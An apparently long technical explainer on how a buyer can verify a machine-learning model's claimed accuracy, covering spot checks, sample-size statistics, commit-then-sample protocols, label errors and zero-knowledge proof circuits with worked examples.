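Anchuri and colleagues use spot checks on a neural network's computation without a zkSNARK. The server runs the model and builds a Merkle tree over the activations, the output values of all the neurons. The client, who has a commitment to the right weights, then checks one path through the network:

1. The client picks a random neuron in the output layer.
2. The server opens the value of that neuron, the values of all the neurons that feed into it, and the weights on those connections.
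3. The client recomputes the neuron's value and rejects the answer if it does not match.
4. The client picks one of the feeding neurons at random and repeats the check, until the path reaches the input.

An earlier version checked neurons scattered across the network. It worked poorly because similar models differ mostly in their late layers, so a check in an early layer usually passes. A path always passes through the late layers, and it ends at the input, which the server cannot alter.

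To find out whether a substitute model would be noticed, Anchuri and colleagues compared the activations of two pairs of models. The first pair was two ResNet-18 image classifiers with about 11 million weights each, one trained to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels. On 3,522 dog pictures with 50 random paths each, the average difference along a path was never below 0.070. The second pair was the language model Llama-2-7B and its chat version, whose weights differ by only about 5%. Their activations differed by about 0.013 in the first block and 0.267 in the last. These differences are related to the mismatch in step 3 but not identical to it.

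The timings are for Llama-2-7B only, in comparison with zkLLM, a zero-knowledge proof system for language models.

| | Random path | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Server's work | 5.8 ms to commit, 0.007 ms per opening | 388.3 s |
| Proof size | about 3.4 MB | 183 kB |
| Client's check | 12.44 ms | 2.36 s |

This speed comes with a weaker guarantee, which Anchuri and colleagues call other-model soundness. It holds against a server that runs a different model and commits to the activations that model produced. A server that makes up its activations may be harder to catch. If it falsifies one neuron in a layer of 4,096, a random path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding that neuron. Catching it 99% of the time would take almost 19,000 paths. At 3.4 megabytes each, paths that did not overlap would total about 64 gigabytes, several times the size of the model.

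The attacks that Anchuri and colleagues tried did not work, but they tried only a few. In one, they swapped the most and least likely words in Llama's output and searched for activations to fit the result. The forged values were always at least 0.031 from the true ones. A client has to tolerate small differences because rounding varies between computers. Another attack worked backwards from the output of a small three-layer network. No forgery passed with a tolerance of 0.0001, but about 73% passed with a tolerance of 0.1. Quantised models, such as the ten-megabyte classifier, remain a subject for future work.

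This method has a more basic problem when the model being sold is secret, because every path reveals weights and activations to the client. Anchuri and colleagues suggest wrapping the path check in a zero-knowledge proof, which would still cover far less computation than a proof of the whole network, but they have not built this. The client also has to choose the path after the server commits, so the result would not convince a judge later. The method suits a cloud service that answers many queries, where a provider who regularly substitutes a cheaper model would eventually get caught. *PrivaDE* (2025), a protocol for data marketplaces, similarly has the prover commit to the model's layers, the inputs and each layer's activations with Merkle trees, then prove only a random selection of the steps.

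### Narrowing a dispute to one step

If two parties run the same computation and get different results, a Merkle tree lets them find the first step where they differ. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) applies this to training. The trainer hashes the weights at regular checkpoints and puts the hashes in a tree, and an auditor repeats the training and builds a second tree. If the roots match, the audit is over. If they differ, the two parties compare the hashes of the left halves of their trees, move to the left half if those differ or the right half if they match, and repeat. With 1,024 checkpoints, ten rounds are enough to find the first checkpoint where the parties disagree. A judge then has to rerun only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it.

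The search works only if honest parties get exactly the same weights, but different graphics cards produce different weights because they add numbers in different orders and round differently. Srivastava and colleagues had the trainer compute in 64-bit precision, round to 32 bits after each operation, and record the direction of rounding wherever another card might round the other way. The auditor rounds in the recorded directions. Three types of card produced identical weights for ResNet-50, which has 23 million weights, and GPT-2, which has 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the records took up about 20 megabytes per training step for GPT-2 and just under 100 for ResNet-50.

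The same search works within a single prediction. *Game of Coding* (2026) describes it for the layers of a network when two parties dispute a result on a blockchain. Anchuri and colleagues have a version for two servers, at least one of which must be honest. For a computation with 16 million activations, the search takes about 24 rounds, after which a referee recomputes one neuron. Both servers need the weights, so a supplier who has not yet been paid could use this method only with an auditor trusted to keep them secret.

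## Choose the test examples and decide how many

After the supplier publishes c and the owner of the test pool publishes the pool's Merkle root, the parties must decide how many images to test and who picks them. Each image adds to the supplier's proving work, but chance affects the result more when the sample is small. If the buyer requires at least 91% accuracy on 1,000 random images, a model with a true accuracy just short of 90% will pass about 16% of the time.

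### A first estimate from Hoeffding's inequality

Write a for the true accuracy and â for the measured accuracy on n images. If the images are independent random draws from the source that the buyer cares about, and the supplier fixed the model beforehand, Hoeffding's inequality limits how often luck can inflate the score by ε or more:

> P(â ≥ a + ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

The buyer chooses a margin ε and an acceptable chance δ of being misled, sets the right-hand side equal to δ, and takes logarithms. This gives 2nε² = ln(1/δ), so n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²). At δ = 5%, ln(1/δ) is about 2.996.

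| Margin ε | Calculation | Images |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2.996 / 0.005 | 600 |
| 2.5 points | 2.996 / 0.00125 | 2,397 |
| 1 point | 2.996 / 0.0002 | 14,979 |

Kang and colleagues get the same sizes, except that they round the middle one down to 2,396. Their printed formula misplaces n, giving e^(−2ε²/n), which would make a larger sample less reliable than a smaller one.

Halving the margin takes four times as many images, while reducing δ from 5% to 0.1% takes only 2.3 times as many. The number of images needed does not depend on the size of the pool.

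Hoeffding's inequality sets too high a threshold for the running example. With 600 images, the buyer would have to require 90% plus 5 points, or 570 correct answers, and a model with a true accuracy of 92% would reach that less than one time in 300. The threshold is this high because the inequality has to hold for every possible accuracy, including 50%, where scores vary most from sample to sample. At accuracy a, the standard deviation of a single answer's score is √(a(1 − a)), which is 0.5 at 50% but only 0.3 at 90%.

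### The exact binomial test

The buyer can instead directly calculate the chance that a model with a true accuracy of 90% gets at least k of n images right. This chance is the sum of C(n, j) · 0.9ʲ · 0.1ⁿ⁻ʲ over all j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j images out of n. The threshold is the smallest k for which the chance is at most 5%. For 600 images, the chance is 5.6% at k = 552 and 4.1% at k = 553, so the supplier needs 553 correct answers.

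This is the one-sided version of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) defines as all the accuracies that an exact binomial test does not reject. With 553 correct answers, the lower end of the one-sided interval is just above 90%. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) restates the bound as a theorem that holds for any classifier and any source of data, so the buyer doesn't need to know how the model works. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) finds the exact bound significantly tighter than Hoeffding's for proportions near 0 or 1, where the accuracies of useful classifiers tend to be.

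The test protects the buyer, but an honest supplier's model can fail it. A model with a true accuracy of 92% gets 553 or more of 600 images right only 48% of the time.

| Images | Correct answers needed | As a share | Chance that a 92% model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 553 | 92.2% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 916 | 91.6% | 70% |
| 1,760 | 1,605 | 91.2% | 90% |
| 2,400 | 2,185 | 91.0% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 9,050 | 90.5% | practically 100% |

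*Thresholds that a 90% model reaches at most 5% of the time*

A normal approximation gives the sample size without trial and error. A normal variable lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean 5% of the time, and more than 1.282 above it 10% of the time. For a 5% chance of a false pass and a 90% chance that the honest supplier succeeds,

> n = ((1.645 · √(0.9 · 0.1) + 1.282 · √(0.92 · 0.08)) / 0.02)² ≈ 1,770.

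The exact calculation gives 1,760 images. A slightly larger sample can be slightly worse because the threshold must be a whole number. At 1,765 images, for example, the honest supplier's chance of passing drops back below 90%. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 13,200 images for the same guarantees.

The number of images depends mostly on how far the model's accuracy exceeds the requirement. By the same formula, a 94% model needs about 400 images and a 91% model about 7,400. A 91% model meets the buyer's requirement but would fail the 1,760-image test more often than not. Its supplier can pay for a larger test or persuade the buyer to accept more risk.

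### Commit, then sample

All of these calculations assume that the images have nothing to do with the model, which need not be true if the supplier sees them before committing. The remedy of Luck and colleagues is a protocol in three steps:

1. The supplier commits to the model and sends c.
2. The buyer draws n fresh examples from the source and sends them.
3. The supplier proves that the committed model reaches the threshold on those examples.

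They also define what a secure test has to achieve. An honest supplier whose model meets the claim should nearly always pass. Any supplier who passes, even a dishonest one, should know a model that matches c and meets a slightly weaker requirement on the whole source, not just on the sample. The requirement has to be weaker because a sample of practical size cannot separate models just above a limit from models just below it. By the formula above, telling a 90% model from an 89.99% model would take about 77 million images.

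Their theorem reduces security to the probability, over the random draw, that a good model fails and the probability that a model below the weaker requirement passes. A cheating supplier's chance of success is then at most the second probability plus the proof system's small error.

Opening the commitment c in two ways is infeasible but not impossible, so c alone does not determine one model. To prove the theorem despite this, Luck and colleagues construct an algorithm that extracts a model from the supplier, draws a new sample and extracts again. If both extractions give the same model, it was fixed before the new sample was drawn, and the ordinary probability bound applies. If they give different models, the supplier has broken the commitment.

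For accuracy, they use Hoeffding's inequality to bound both probabilities by 2e^(−2nε²), where n is the number of test examples and ε is the error margin (δ in their notation). If the supplier claims an error rate of t, the test allows a measured error rate of up to t + ε and guarantees a true error rate of at most t + 2ε. They suggest 10,000 examples for ε = 0.02 or 40,000 for ε = 0.01, either of which keeps both probabilities below 0.1%.

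In the running example, the claimed error rate is 8%. With ε = 0.01, the threshold is 91% and the guaranteed accuracy is 90%, which is what the buyer needs, but the proof has to cover 40,000 images. With ε = 0.02, the guaranteed accuracy is only 88%. The exact binomial calculation allows a much smaller test set. With 10,000 images and a threshold of 9,100 correct answers, the chance that a model with 90% accuracy passes is less than 1 in 2,000, and so is the chance that a model with 92% accuracy fails.

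Many published systems do not specify whether the supplier must commit to a model before seeing the test data. Luck and colleagues examined nine protocols for proving properties of models and found six at least partly vulnerable, often because they do not say when the supplier sees the test data or because they suggest a public dataset. Kang and colleagues have the supplier commit first, and Luck and colleagues consider that protocol safe from this problem.

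### Who draws the sample

The simplest method is for the buyer to bring a secret test set. In the protocol of Kang and colleagues, the buyer publishes a hash of the set, then reveals the images after the supplier has committed to the model. The hash prevents either side from later disputing which images were in the set. The buyer is sure that the images are fresh, but the supplier has to worry that the buyer picked unusually hard ones or mislabelled some.

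Kang and colleagues address this by letting the supplier choose a random subset of the test images, run the model on it privately, and then decide whether to go on. The proof covers only the remaining images. Since the model is already fixed, this preview cannot bias the score on the rest. But a supplier with a poor model can withdraw and try another buyer, so Kang and colleagues suggest that buyers deal only with suppliers whose failure rate is at most 1%.

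A random draw from a committed pool gives the supplier better protection, because the pool's owner can't handpick the 1,760 images. It works as follows:

1. The owner publishes the pool's Merkle root, and the supplier publishes c together with the hash of a secret random number s.
2. The buyer sends a random number b.
3. The supplier reveals s, and both sides compute a seed by hashing c, the root, s and b together.
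4. They hash the seed with the counters 1, 2, 3 and so on, and take each result modulo 100,000 as the position of an image, skipping repeats, until they have 1,760 positions.
5. The owner opens those images.

The seed is unpredictable as long as one of the two numbers is random. The supplier, who learns the seed first, could refuse to reveal s after seeing an unwelcome result, so the buyer should treat a refusal as a failed test.

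The pool must also stay secret until the supplier has committed. If the supplier could train on all 100,000 images, a random draw would only estimate the score on images the model had seen. If the pool is a random sample from the buyer's source and the supplier hasn't seen it, a random subset of it is also a random sample from that source, and the exact test applies unchanged.

A public random beacon, a service that publishes a new random value at regular intervals, can replace the exchange of random numbers. The parties agree in advance to use the value due at a certain time, and the supplier publishes c before then. Tan, Gascón and colleagues, in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, discuss beacons as a source of random seeds for training, and object that they add an outside dependency and another party to trust. But when the randomness comes from the verifier,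 the prover has to repeat the work for every new verifier, and the same holds for accuracy tests. With a beacon, one proof can serve many buyers, provided that they all trust the pool.

The last option is to use c as the seed. This needs no beacon or exchange of messages, but the supplier can keep changing the salt, as with the spot checks, until it gets a sample it likes. If a model that ought to fail has a 5% chance of passing on any one sample, the chance that it passes on at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, after 20 salts and more than 99% after 100. Tan and colleagues describe the same weakness in training, where a prover who derives the seed from a commitment to the training data can keep changing the commitment's randomness until he gets a seed he likes. In their experiments, choosing among 1,000 training seeds was enough to flip up to 13.4% of a model's confident predictions.

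If the supplier knows the pool, it can run the model on all 100,000 images once and record which answers are right. It can then test each salt with a few hundred short hashes. If the model's true accuracy is 88%, about one salt in 1,700 gives a 600-image sample with at least 553 correct answers, and the supplier can find one in about a second. If its true accuracy is 85%, about one salt in 13 million does.

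A much larger sample would fix this. Song's standard for spot checks requires the chance of a false pass to stay below 2⁻⁴⁰ over 2⁶⁴ attempts, so a 90% model could have only a 2⁻¹⁰⁴ chance of passing on each sample. An honest 92% model would then need about 29,000 images to pass even half the time. Exchanging two random numbers takes much less work.

### Using test images more than once

The supplier must see the sample to make the proof, so those images cannot test that supplier's next model. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained networks on their test images as a check on their experiment, and every network reached 100% accuracy on both image benchmarks. The pool of 100,000 images is therefore enough for 56 separate samples of 1,760, or ten of 10,000. Luck and colleagues conclude that auditors must keep collecting new data, test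 continuously on customers' queries, or hide the test data with secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute on data that none of them reveals.

Keeping the images secret is not enough, because scores also leak information. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) recounts that by 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition for AI reasoning, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 secret tasks, and that they acknowledged the risk of overfitting. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) explains that once a developer chooses the next model in response to earlier scores, the model and the test set are no longer independent, so Hoeffding's inequality does not directly apply.

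Reusing a test set makes its results less reliable, and how quickly this happens depends on what its owner reveals. If developers submit k models one after another and the owner reports only clear improvements on the best score so far, the test set has to grow only in proportion to log k. If the owner answers every query accurately, it has to grow with √k. Allouah and Duchi proved that reporting only the best results does not help much when there are many criteria, such as separate scores for different tasks, because many more models can then be the best at something. In their deliberate attacks on four language-model benchmarks, 95% of attacks produced a model that ranked first on the reused test set but not on fresh data when the attacker saw results for individual tasks, compared with 49% when the attacker saw only new overall records. A buyer who plans to test several versions from one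 supplier on a hidden set should therefore report only a pass or a fail, not scores by class.

Ordinary research practice seems to do less damage. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks and compared picking the best of 30 settings by validation score with picking it by test score. Using the test set inflated the results on every benchmark, but often by less than other sources of noise, and it hardly changed the ranking of the models. Allouah and Duchi also cite an analysis of more than a hundred data-science competitions on Kaggle, which found little severe overfitting. These findings are about rankings, but a buyer compares a score with a fixed threshold. In the running example, an inflation of two points would equal the entire difference between the claim and the minimum.

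A supplier can also get a flattering score by testing many models and showing only the best. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, calculate that if 50 models all have a true accuracy of 86%, the best can be expected to score 91.2% on a 200-example test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes this happening on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, where companies could test several private variants and submit only the strongest. It recommends strictly limiting private variants and permanently publishing every tested variant's score.

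If the buyer agrees to several attempts, the simplest correction is to divide δ by their number. With 20 attempts, each can have at most a 0.25% chance of a false pass. This raises the threshold on 600 images from 553 correct to 561, which a model with a true accuracy of 92% reaches only about 10% of the time on a given attempt. It is better to allow one attempt and use a larger sample.

### Wrong labels

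The circuit compares predictions with labels, so a wrong label usually counts against an accurate model. Suppose 2% of the labels in the pool are wrong, and the errors are independent of the model's predictions. A classifier that is right about 92% of the images will then agree with roughly 0.92 · 0.98, or 90.2%, of the labels. On the 1,760-image test, its chance of passing falls from 90% to about 8%.

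Label error rates can be much higher than 2%. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the validation set of ImageNet, the most widely used image-recognition benchmark. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

After the corrections, accuracy rose by at most 1.2 points for conventionally trained classifiers and by 5 to 6 points for multimodal language models. Part of the increase comes from the new scoring, which accepts any of an image's valid labels. The conventional classifiers probably gained less because they had learned ImageNet's labelling habits, including its mistakes, from its training data. A supplier who trained on data from the same labellers as the buyer's pool could have a similar advantage.

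Selecting difficult images increases the share of wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimated that about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that models tend to get wrong, have a wrong label. A buyer who fills a secret test set with images that earlier models got wrong will collect many labelling errors along with the hard cases.

Labels should be corrected before the owner publishes the pool's root. If the supplier objects to labels after the draw, it will tend to object only where its model was marked wrong, and correcting just those labels can raise the score but not lower it. Someone who does not know the model's predictions should instead check the whole sample, and both parties should accept the result, including any corrections that lower the score. Volkov and colleagues found that even trained annotators needed several passes, because they discovered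 many of the ambiguous cases only while labelling.

### Images unlike the buyer's own

The test predicts accuracy only on the source that the sample came from. Fregonara and colleagues describe an experiment in which Recht and others built new ImageNet test sets, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new images was 11 to 14% lower, largely because they differed slightly from the old ones and not because developers had overfitted to the old ones. A drop of that size would lower the 92% classifier's accuracy to about 80%. The buyer should therefore fill the pool with images from its own cameras, customers or clinics, in roughly the proportions in which they will arrive after the purchase.

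Images from one source can also be so similar that they provide less information than the same number of independent images. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 short stretches of brain recordings from 30 people. For a claim about new people, the sample size is 30, not 600. When the similarity is weaker, the usual correction is to divide the number of images, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per person and ρ is the correlation between the model's results on two images of the same person. With 20 images each and a correlation of 0.1, 600 images provide about as much information as 207 independent ones. The exact binomial test, which assumes independent images, would then accept more than 5% of the models it should reject. To avoid this, the buyer can include only one image per patient, customer or camera session in the pool.

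A model may also do badly on one class despite a good overall score. If the 600 images cover ten classes equally, each class has only 60, and getting 54 of those right rules out only accuracies below about 81% for that class. A buyer who depends on one class, such as a rare disease, should ask for a separate sample of it and agree on a threshold for that class before the supplier commits.

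## Turn the predictions and the score into a circuit

After the draw, both parties know the 1,760 test images, their labels and the threshold of 1,605 correct answers. The supplier now has to prove that the weights behind c reach that threshold. The circuit for this must already exist, because the buyer needs its source code before the draw, but the supplier can fill in the values only now. The circuit does six things:

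1. Recompute the commitment from the hidden weights and salt, and compare it with c.
2. Compute every layer of the network for every image.
3. Find the class with the largest output.
4. Compare that class with the label.
5. Add up the matches.
6. Compare the total with the threshold.

Apart from the hash, nearly all the constraints come from the layers. The last four steps add few constraints, but a mistake in them can give a useless model a perfect score.

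### Layers in whole numbers

Ordinary software runs neural networks in floating-point arithmetic, which takes a lot of computation to imitate with whole numbers modulo a prime. Kang and colleagues therefore write proofs for networks whose weights and activations are 8-bit integers. A layer of such a network needs dot products, rescaling, and a non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

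Their circuit arranges all its values in a grid. A gate is an equation that the cells of one row must satisfy, and an extra column of zeros and ones, the selector, switches the gate on only in the rows that need it. Copy constraints force cells in different rows to be equal, so that the result of one row can be an input of another. The dot-product gate takes a fixed number N of inputs x and weights w:

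> c = (x₁ − z) · w₁ + (x₂ − z) · w₂ + … + (x_N − z) · w_N

Here z is the zero point, the integer that represents the real number 0. A neuron with fewer than N inputs gets zero weights in the spare cells. A neuron with more inputs uses several rows, and an addition gate sums the partial results. Kang and colleagues use these two gates for all the linear layers of MobileNet, including the convolutions.

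The result c can be a 32-bit number on the wrong scale, so the circuit has to multiply it by a factor such as 0.0147 to get back to 8 bits. The circuit replaces this factor with a fraction, say 15/1024. If c is 9,000, the circuit computes 135,000/1,024 = 131.8 and rounds down to 131, whereas the exact factor would give 132.

A circuit cannot round, so the supplier provides the quotient and the remainder, and the circuit checks them. Gold, Freiberg and colleagues (2025) set out the equations in *JSTprove*. Here the circuit checks that 135,000 = 1,024 · 131 + 856 and that the remainder lies between 0 and 1,023. Without the second check, the supplier could claim a quotient of 200 and a remainder of −69,800, and the equation would still hold.

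ReLU also needs a range check, because its output depends on whether the input is negative. One method is to split the number into bits, as a SHA-256 circuit does, and read the sign from the top bit. Kang and colleagues instead use a lookup table that lists every possible input with its correct output, and the proof shows that each input-output pair in the circuit occurs in the table. One table covers the rounding, the ReLU and the cut-off at 255. The layers have different scale factors, so each would normally need its own table. Kang and colleagues give all the fractions the same denominator so that every layer can share one.

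A lookup argument, as Campanelli, Faonio and colleagues, in *Lookup Arguments*, define it, proves that every value in a short committed list occurs in a larger committed table. A popular method, which the ezkl toolkit of South and colleagues uses, compares two sums of fractions. Suppose the circuit looks up the values 3, 3 and 0 in a table of the numbers from 0 to 24. The supplier commits to how often each table entry occurs, and the proof then checks this equation at a random number X:

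> 1/(X − 3) + 1/(X − 3) + 1/(X − 0) = 2/(X − 3) + 1/(X − 0)

The left side has one term per lookup, and the right side has one term for each table entry that occurs. If the circuit had looked up 30, the left side would contain 1/(X − 30), which nothing on the right side could cancel, so the equation would fail at almost every X. For a table of pairs, the circuit first merges each input and its output into one number with another random factor.

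### A classifier small enough to check by hand

A toy classifier has two input pixels with values from 0 to 7, two classes called 0 and 1, and four weights from −8 to 7. The weights are 3 and −2 for class 0, and −1 and 5 for class 1. The circuit works modulo 1,009, so it stores −2 as 1,007. The buyer requires two correct answers out of three.

For the commitment, the supplier runs the toy hash from the Merkle tree example, now modulo 1,009, over a salt of 20 and the four weights:

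- 3 · 20 + 7 · 3 + 2 = 83
- 3 · 83 + 7 · (−2) + 2 = 237
- 3 · 237 + 7 · (−1) + 2 = 706
- 3 · 706 + 7 · 5 + 2 = 2,155, which leaves 137

The supplier published c = 137 before the draw. The circuit repeats the four steps with the hidden weights. Four lookups check that each weight is between −8 and 7, so the weighted sums lie between −112 and 98 and cannot wrap around modulo 1,009.

A second table lists the output for each possible sum, which is the sum divided by 4 and rounded down, or 0 if the result is negative. The toy classifier uses these outputs as the scores of the two classes, while a larger network would pass them to its next layer.

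| Constraint | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public image (x₁, x₂) and label y | (5, 1), 0 | (2, 4), 1 | (5, 3), 1 |
| u = 3x₁ − 2x₂ | 13 | −2 | 9 |
| v = −x₁ + 5x₂ | 0 | 18 | 10 |
| (u, a) is in the table | a = 3 | a = 0 | a = 2 |
| (v, b) is in the table | b = 0 | b = 4 | b = 2 |
| p · p = p (the predicted class is 0 or 1) | p = 0 | p = 1 | p = 0 |
| d = a − b + p · (2b − 2a − 1) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
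| d is between 0 and 24 | yes | yes | yes |
| m = 1 − p − y + 2py (1 for a match) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The equation for d enforces the choice of the larger score. If p is 0, d equals a − b, which is negative if class 0 scores lower than class 1. If p is 1, d equals b − a − 1, which is negative unless class 1 scores strictly higher.

Finally, the circuit adds the matches, 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, subtracts the threshold of 2, and looks up the difference, 0, in the table of numbers from 0 to 24. A total of 1 would give −1, which the circuit stores as 1,008. That number is not in the table, so the supplier could not make a proof. The circuit has 34 constraints: eight for the weights and the hash, eight for each of the three examples, and two for the total.

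### Ties and the largest output

In the third example, both classes score 2, and the tie goes to class 0, which is the wrong prediction. A supplier who set p to 1 would get d = −1 and fail the lookup. If the equation lacked its "− 1", either choice would pass, and the supplier could pick the class that matches the label. A network whose weights are all zero would then tie on every image and get 100% accuracy. A buyer who audits the circuit should check for the "− 1" first, because 8-bit outputs tie more often than floating-point ones.

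South and colleagues' method for finding a maximum also needs a rule for ties. To prove that 4 is the larger of the scores 0 and 4, their circuit subtracts 3 from each, giving −3 and 1, and applies ReLU, giving 0 and 1. It then checks that every result is 0 or 1, which means no score exceeds 4, and that at least one result is 1, which means 4 is among the scores. These checks prove the largest value but not which class has it, and in a tie more than one class does.

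If the circuit only has to show that the score reaches a threshold, it does not need to find the predicted class. It can allow m = 1 only when the correct label's output, s_y, exceeds the output s_j of every wrong class j, which it checks by looking up m · (s_y − s_j − 1) for each j. With 1,000 classes, this takes 999 lookups per image. A supplier could falsely enter m = 0 for a correct prediction, but that would only lower its own score.

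### Sumcheck

If the classifier uses each weight once per image, testing 1,760 images takes 17.6 billion multiplications. Even with gates that combine many multiplications in a row, the circuit is very large. The sumcheck protocol can prove that a long sum of products is correct without a constraint for each product. *SafetyNets* (2017) applied it to neural networks run on an untrusted cloud server.

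Suppose the supplier claims that the dot product of (3, 1, 2, 4) and (2, 5, 1, 3) is 25.

1. The supplier splits each vector in half and draws a straight line from each number in the first half (at X = 0) to its counterpart in the second half (at X = 1). The first vector becomes (3 − X, 1 + 3X) and the second becomes (2 − X, 5 − 2X). Their dot product is 11 + 8X − 5X², and the supplier sends these three coefficients.
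2. The buyer checks that the values at 0 and 1, which are 11 and 14, add up to 25.
3. The buyer picks a random number, say 2. Setting X to 2 shrinks the vectors to (1, 7) and (0, 1), and the supplier now has to prove that their dot product is 11 + 16 − 20 = 7.
4. The supplier repeats the first step and sends X + 6X². Its values at 0 and 1 are 0 and 7, which add up to 7. The buyer picks 3, and the new claim is 57.
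5. The vectors have shrunk to the single numbers 19 and 3, and 19 · 3 is indeed 57.

A supplier who claimed 26 would have to send a different polynomial in the first round, because the true one gives 25. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so they almost certainly differ at a random number from a large range. The false claim then carries over to the next round, and the last multiplication fails.

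The buyer never handles the full vectors. The number 3 comes from the input vector, which the buyer can shrink without help if it is a public image. The number 19 comes from the hidden weights, and the supplier proves it with a polynomial commitment like the one Artemis uses. Ten million weights take 24 rounds, since 2²⁴ is about 16.8 million. *FairZK* (2025) gives the general rule that proof size grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the prover's work grows in proportion to the length of the vectors. In this basic form, the messages reveal something about the weights, so zero-knowledge versions mask the messages. Non-interactive versions replace the buyer's random numbers with hashes, as Artemis does.

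For a whole layer, the supplier first combines the rows and columns of the matrices with random factors, a shortcut similar to Wang's check of a matrix product at a random point. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces the 1.76 billion multiplications for the 1,760 images to one dot product of length 1,000, which takes ten rounds, plus the combining, which is far less work than the original multiplications.

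Many recent systems rely on sumcheck because the supplier does not have to commit to the individual products, and committing is the slow part of many proof systems. Sumcheck also suits neural networks, because a protocol called GKR applies it one layer at a time, from the output back to the input. Gold and colleagues name two other toolkits that use GKR or parts of it, DeepProve and zkPyTorch. The circuits still need lookups or bits for rescaling and ReLU. *SafetyNets* avoided them by accepting only networks that consist of additions and multiplications, and Kang and colleagues point out that it did not hide the weights.

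### Systems that prove accuracy

zkDT (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2020) was the first system for proving a model's accuracy while hiding the model. It works on decision trees, which classify an example through a series of questions about it. According to Texas A&M University's *Researchers develop new protocols to validate integrity of machine learning models* (2021), general-purpose methods would have taken several days or months to prove the accuracy of common models, while zkDT took less than 300 seconds for a decision tree. The tree had 1,029 nodes, and the test set had 5,000 examples.

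Campanelli and colleagues explain that zkDT commits to the model with a Merkle tree whose nodes are those of the decision tree. To prove one prediction, the supplier opens the path from the root to the leaf that gives the answer. To prove accuracy on many examples with less work, the circuit checks the whole tree once.

The later design by Campanelli and colleagues stores the decision tree as a table with one row per leaf. They point out that a dishonest supplier could enter the same leaf twice, once with label 0 and once with label 1, and make every prediction correct by using whichever row matched the test label. To prevent this, they add a separate proof that the table describes a real decision tree. The security analysis of zkDT assumed an honest commitment, though Campanelli and colleagues believe its accuracy proof would be safe without this assumption because it checks the full tree.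 A neural network with a fixed architecture does not have this problem, because any ten million bytes are a valid set of weights.

A year later, Liu and colleagues introduced zkCNN, which uses sumcheck for convolutional networks. It proves each convolution through the Fourier transform, which turns the convolution into ordinary multiplication. In theory, the extra work for the proof grows more slowly than the work of computing the convolution. For VGG16, an image classifier with 15 million weights, generating a proof for one image took 88.3 seconds, and the 341-kilobyte proof took 59.3 milliseconds to check. The widely quoted speedup of 1,264 times over an earlier system, vCNN, is an estimate, as Liu and colleagues note in their video summary. They measured a speedup of 213 times over another system, ZEN, on a much smaller network.

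The accuracy proof in zkCNN covered 20 images. A classifier with a true accuracy of 90% gets all 20 right about 12% of the time, so even a perfect score would not satisfy the buyer in the running example. *pvCNN* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2022) addresses a different setting, in which several testers hold private test data. It combines zkSNARKs with homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data.

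Kang and colleagues took the opposite approach to zkCNN, using a general-purpose proof system with carefully designed gates and tables. Their largest MobileNet, which ranked the correct label among its top five for 79% of images, took 2,458 seconds per image to prove. Their smallest network took 163 seconds, and they estimated that zkCNN would need at least 1,597 seconds for the same network. They scaled up published figures to get this estimate because they could not reproduce the earlier systems, and it is hard to reconcile with zkCNN's 88.3 seconds for a network with far more weights.

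South and colleagues wanted a tool that would work for any model. Their toolkit, ezkl, reads models in ONNX, a standard file format that common machine-learning software can export. It turns each operation into a combination of dot products, running sums or products, elementwise arithmetic and lookups, then proves each prediction separately. They call a collection of these proofs, together with the hash of the weights, a verifiable evaluation attestation.

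| Model | Weights | Constraints | Proving time | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 30 | 62 | 0.1 s | 715 KB |
| Support vector machine | 30 | 626 | 0.3 s | 16 MB |
| Random forest | 80 | 3,627 | 2.9 s | 276 MB |
| Small fully connected network | 3,600 | 1,920 | 0.3 s | 14 MB |
| Small convolutional network | 19,800 | 35,840 | 3.1 s | 390 MB |
| LSTM (a network for sequences) | 29,000 | 495,700 | 35 s | 4.1 GB |
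| Image decoder | 1,065,000 | 2.0 million | 142 s | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT (a small language model) | 250,000 | 9.4 million | 2,781 s | 219 GB |

*Time and key size for one proof in the tests by South and colleagues*

They initially ran these tests on a ten-core processor with a terabyte of memory and no graphics card. The nanoGPT time is for a single token, which is a word or part of a word. Proving the small convolutional network's predictions on all 10,000 images of the standard handwritten-digit test set, one after another, would take about 8.6 hours.

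The number of weights is a poor predictor of proving time. The language model has a quarter of the image decoder's weights but takes 20 times as long, because it uses each weight many more times. South and colleagues explain that the proof system rounds the number of constraints up to the next power of two. The decoder has just under 2²¹ constraints, so by this rule 5% more would roughly double its proving time. The main obstacle to larger models was the proving key, which has to fit in memory.

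JSTprove, the toolkit that Gold and colleagues released in October 2025, also reads ONNX files, but it uses sumcheck. On a MacBook with 36 gigabytes of memory, a proof took 13.9 seconds for a network with 1.6 million weights and one convolutional layer, and 16.8 seconds for one with 440,000 weights and 16 convolutional layers. Circuit preparation ran out of memory when the pictures were enlarged from 84 to 112 pixels a side.

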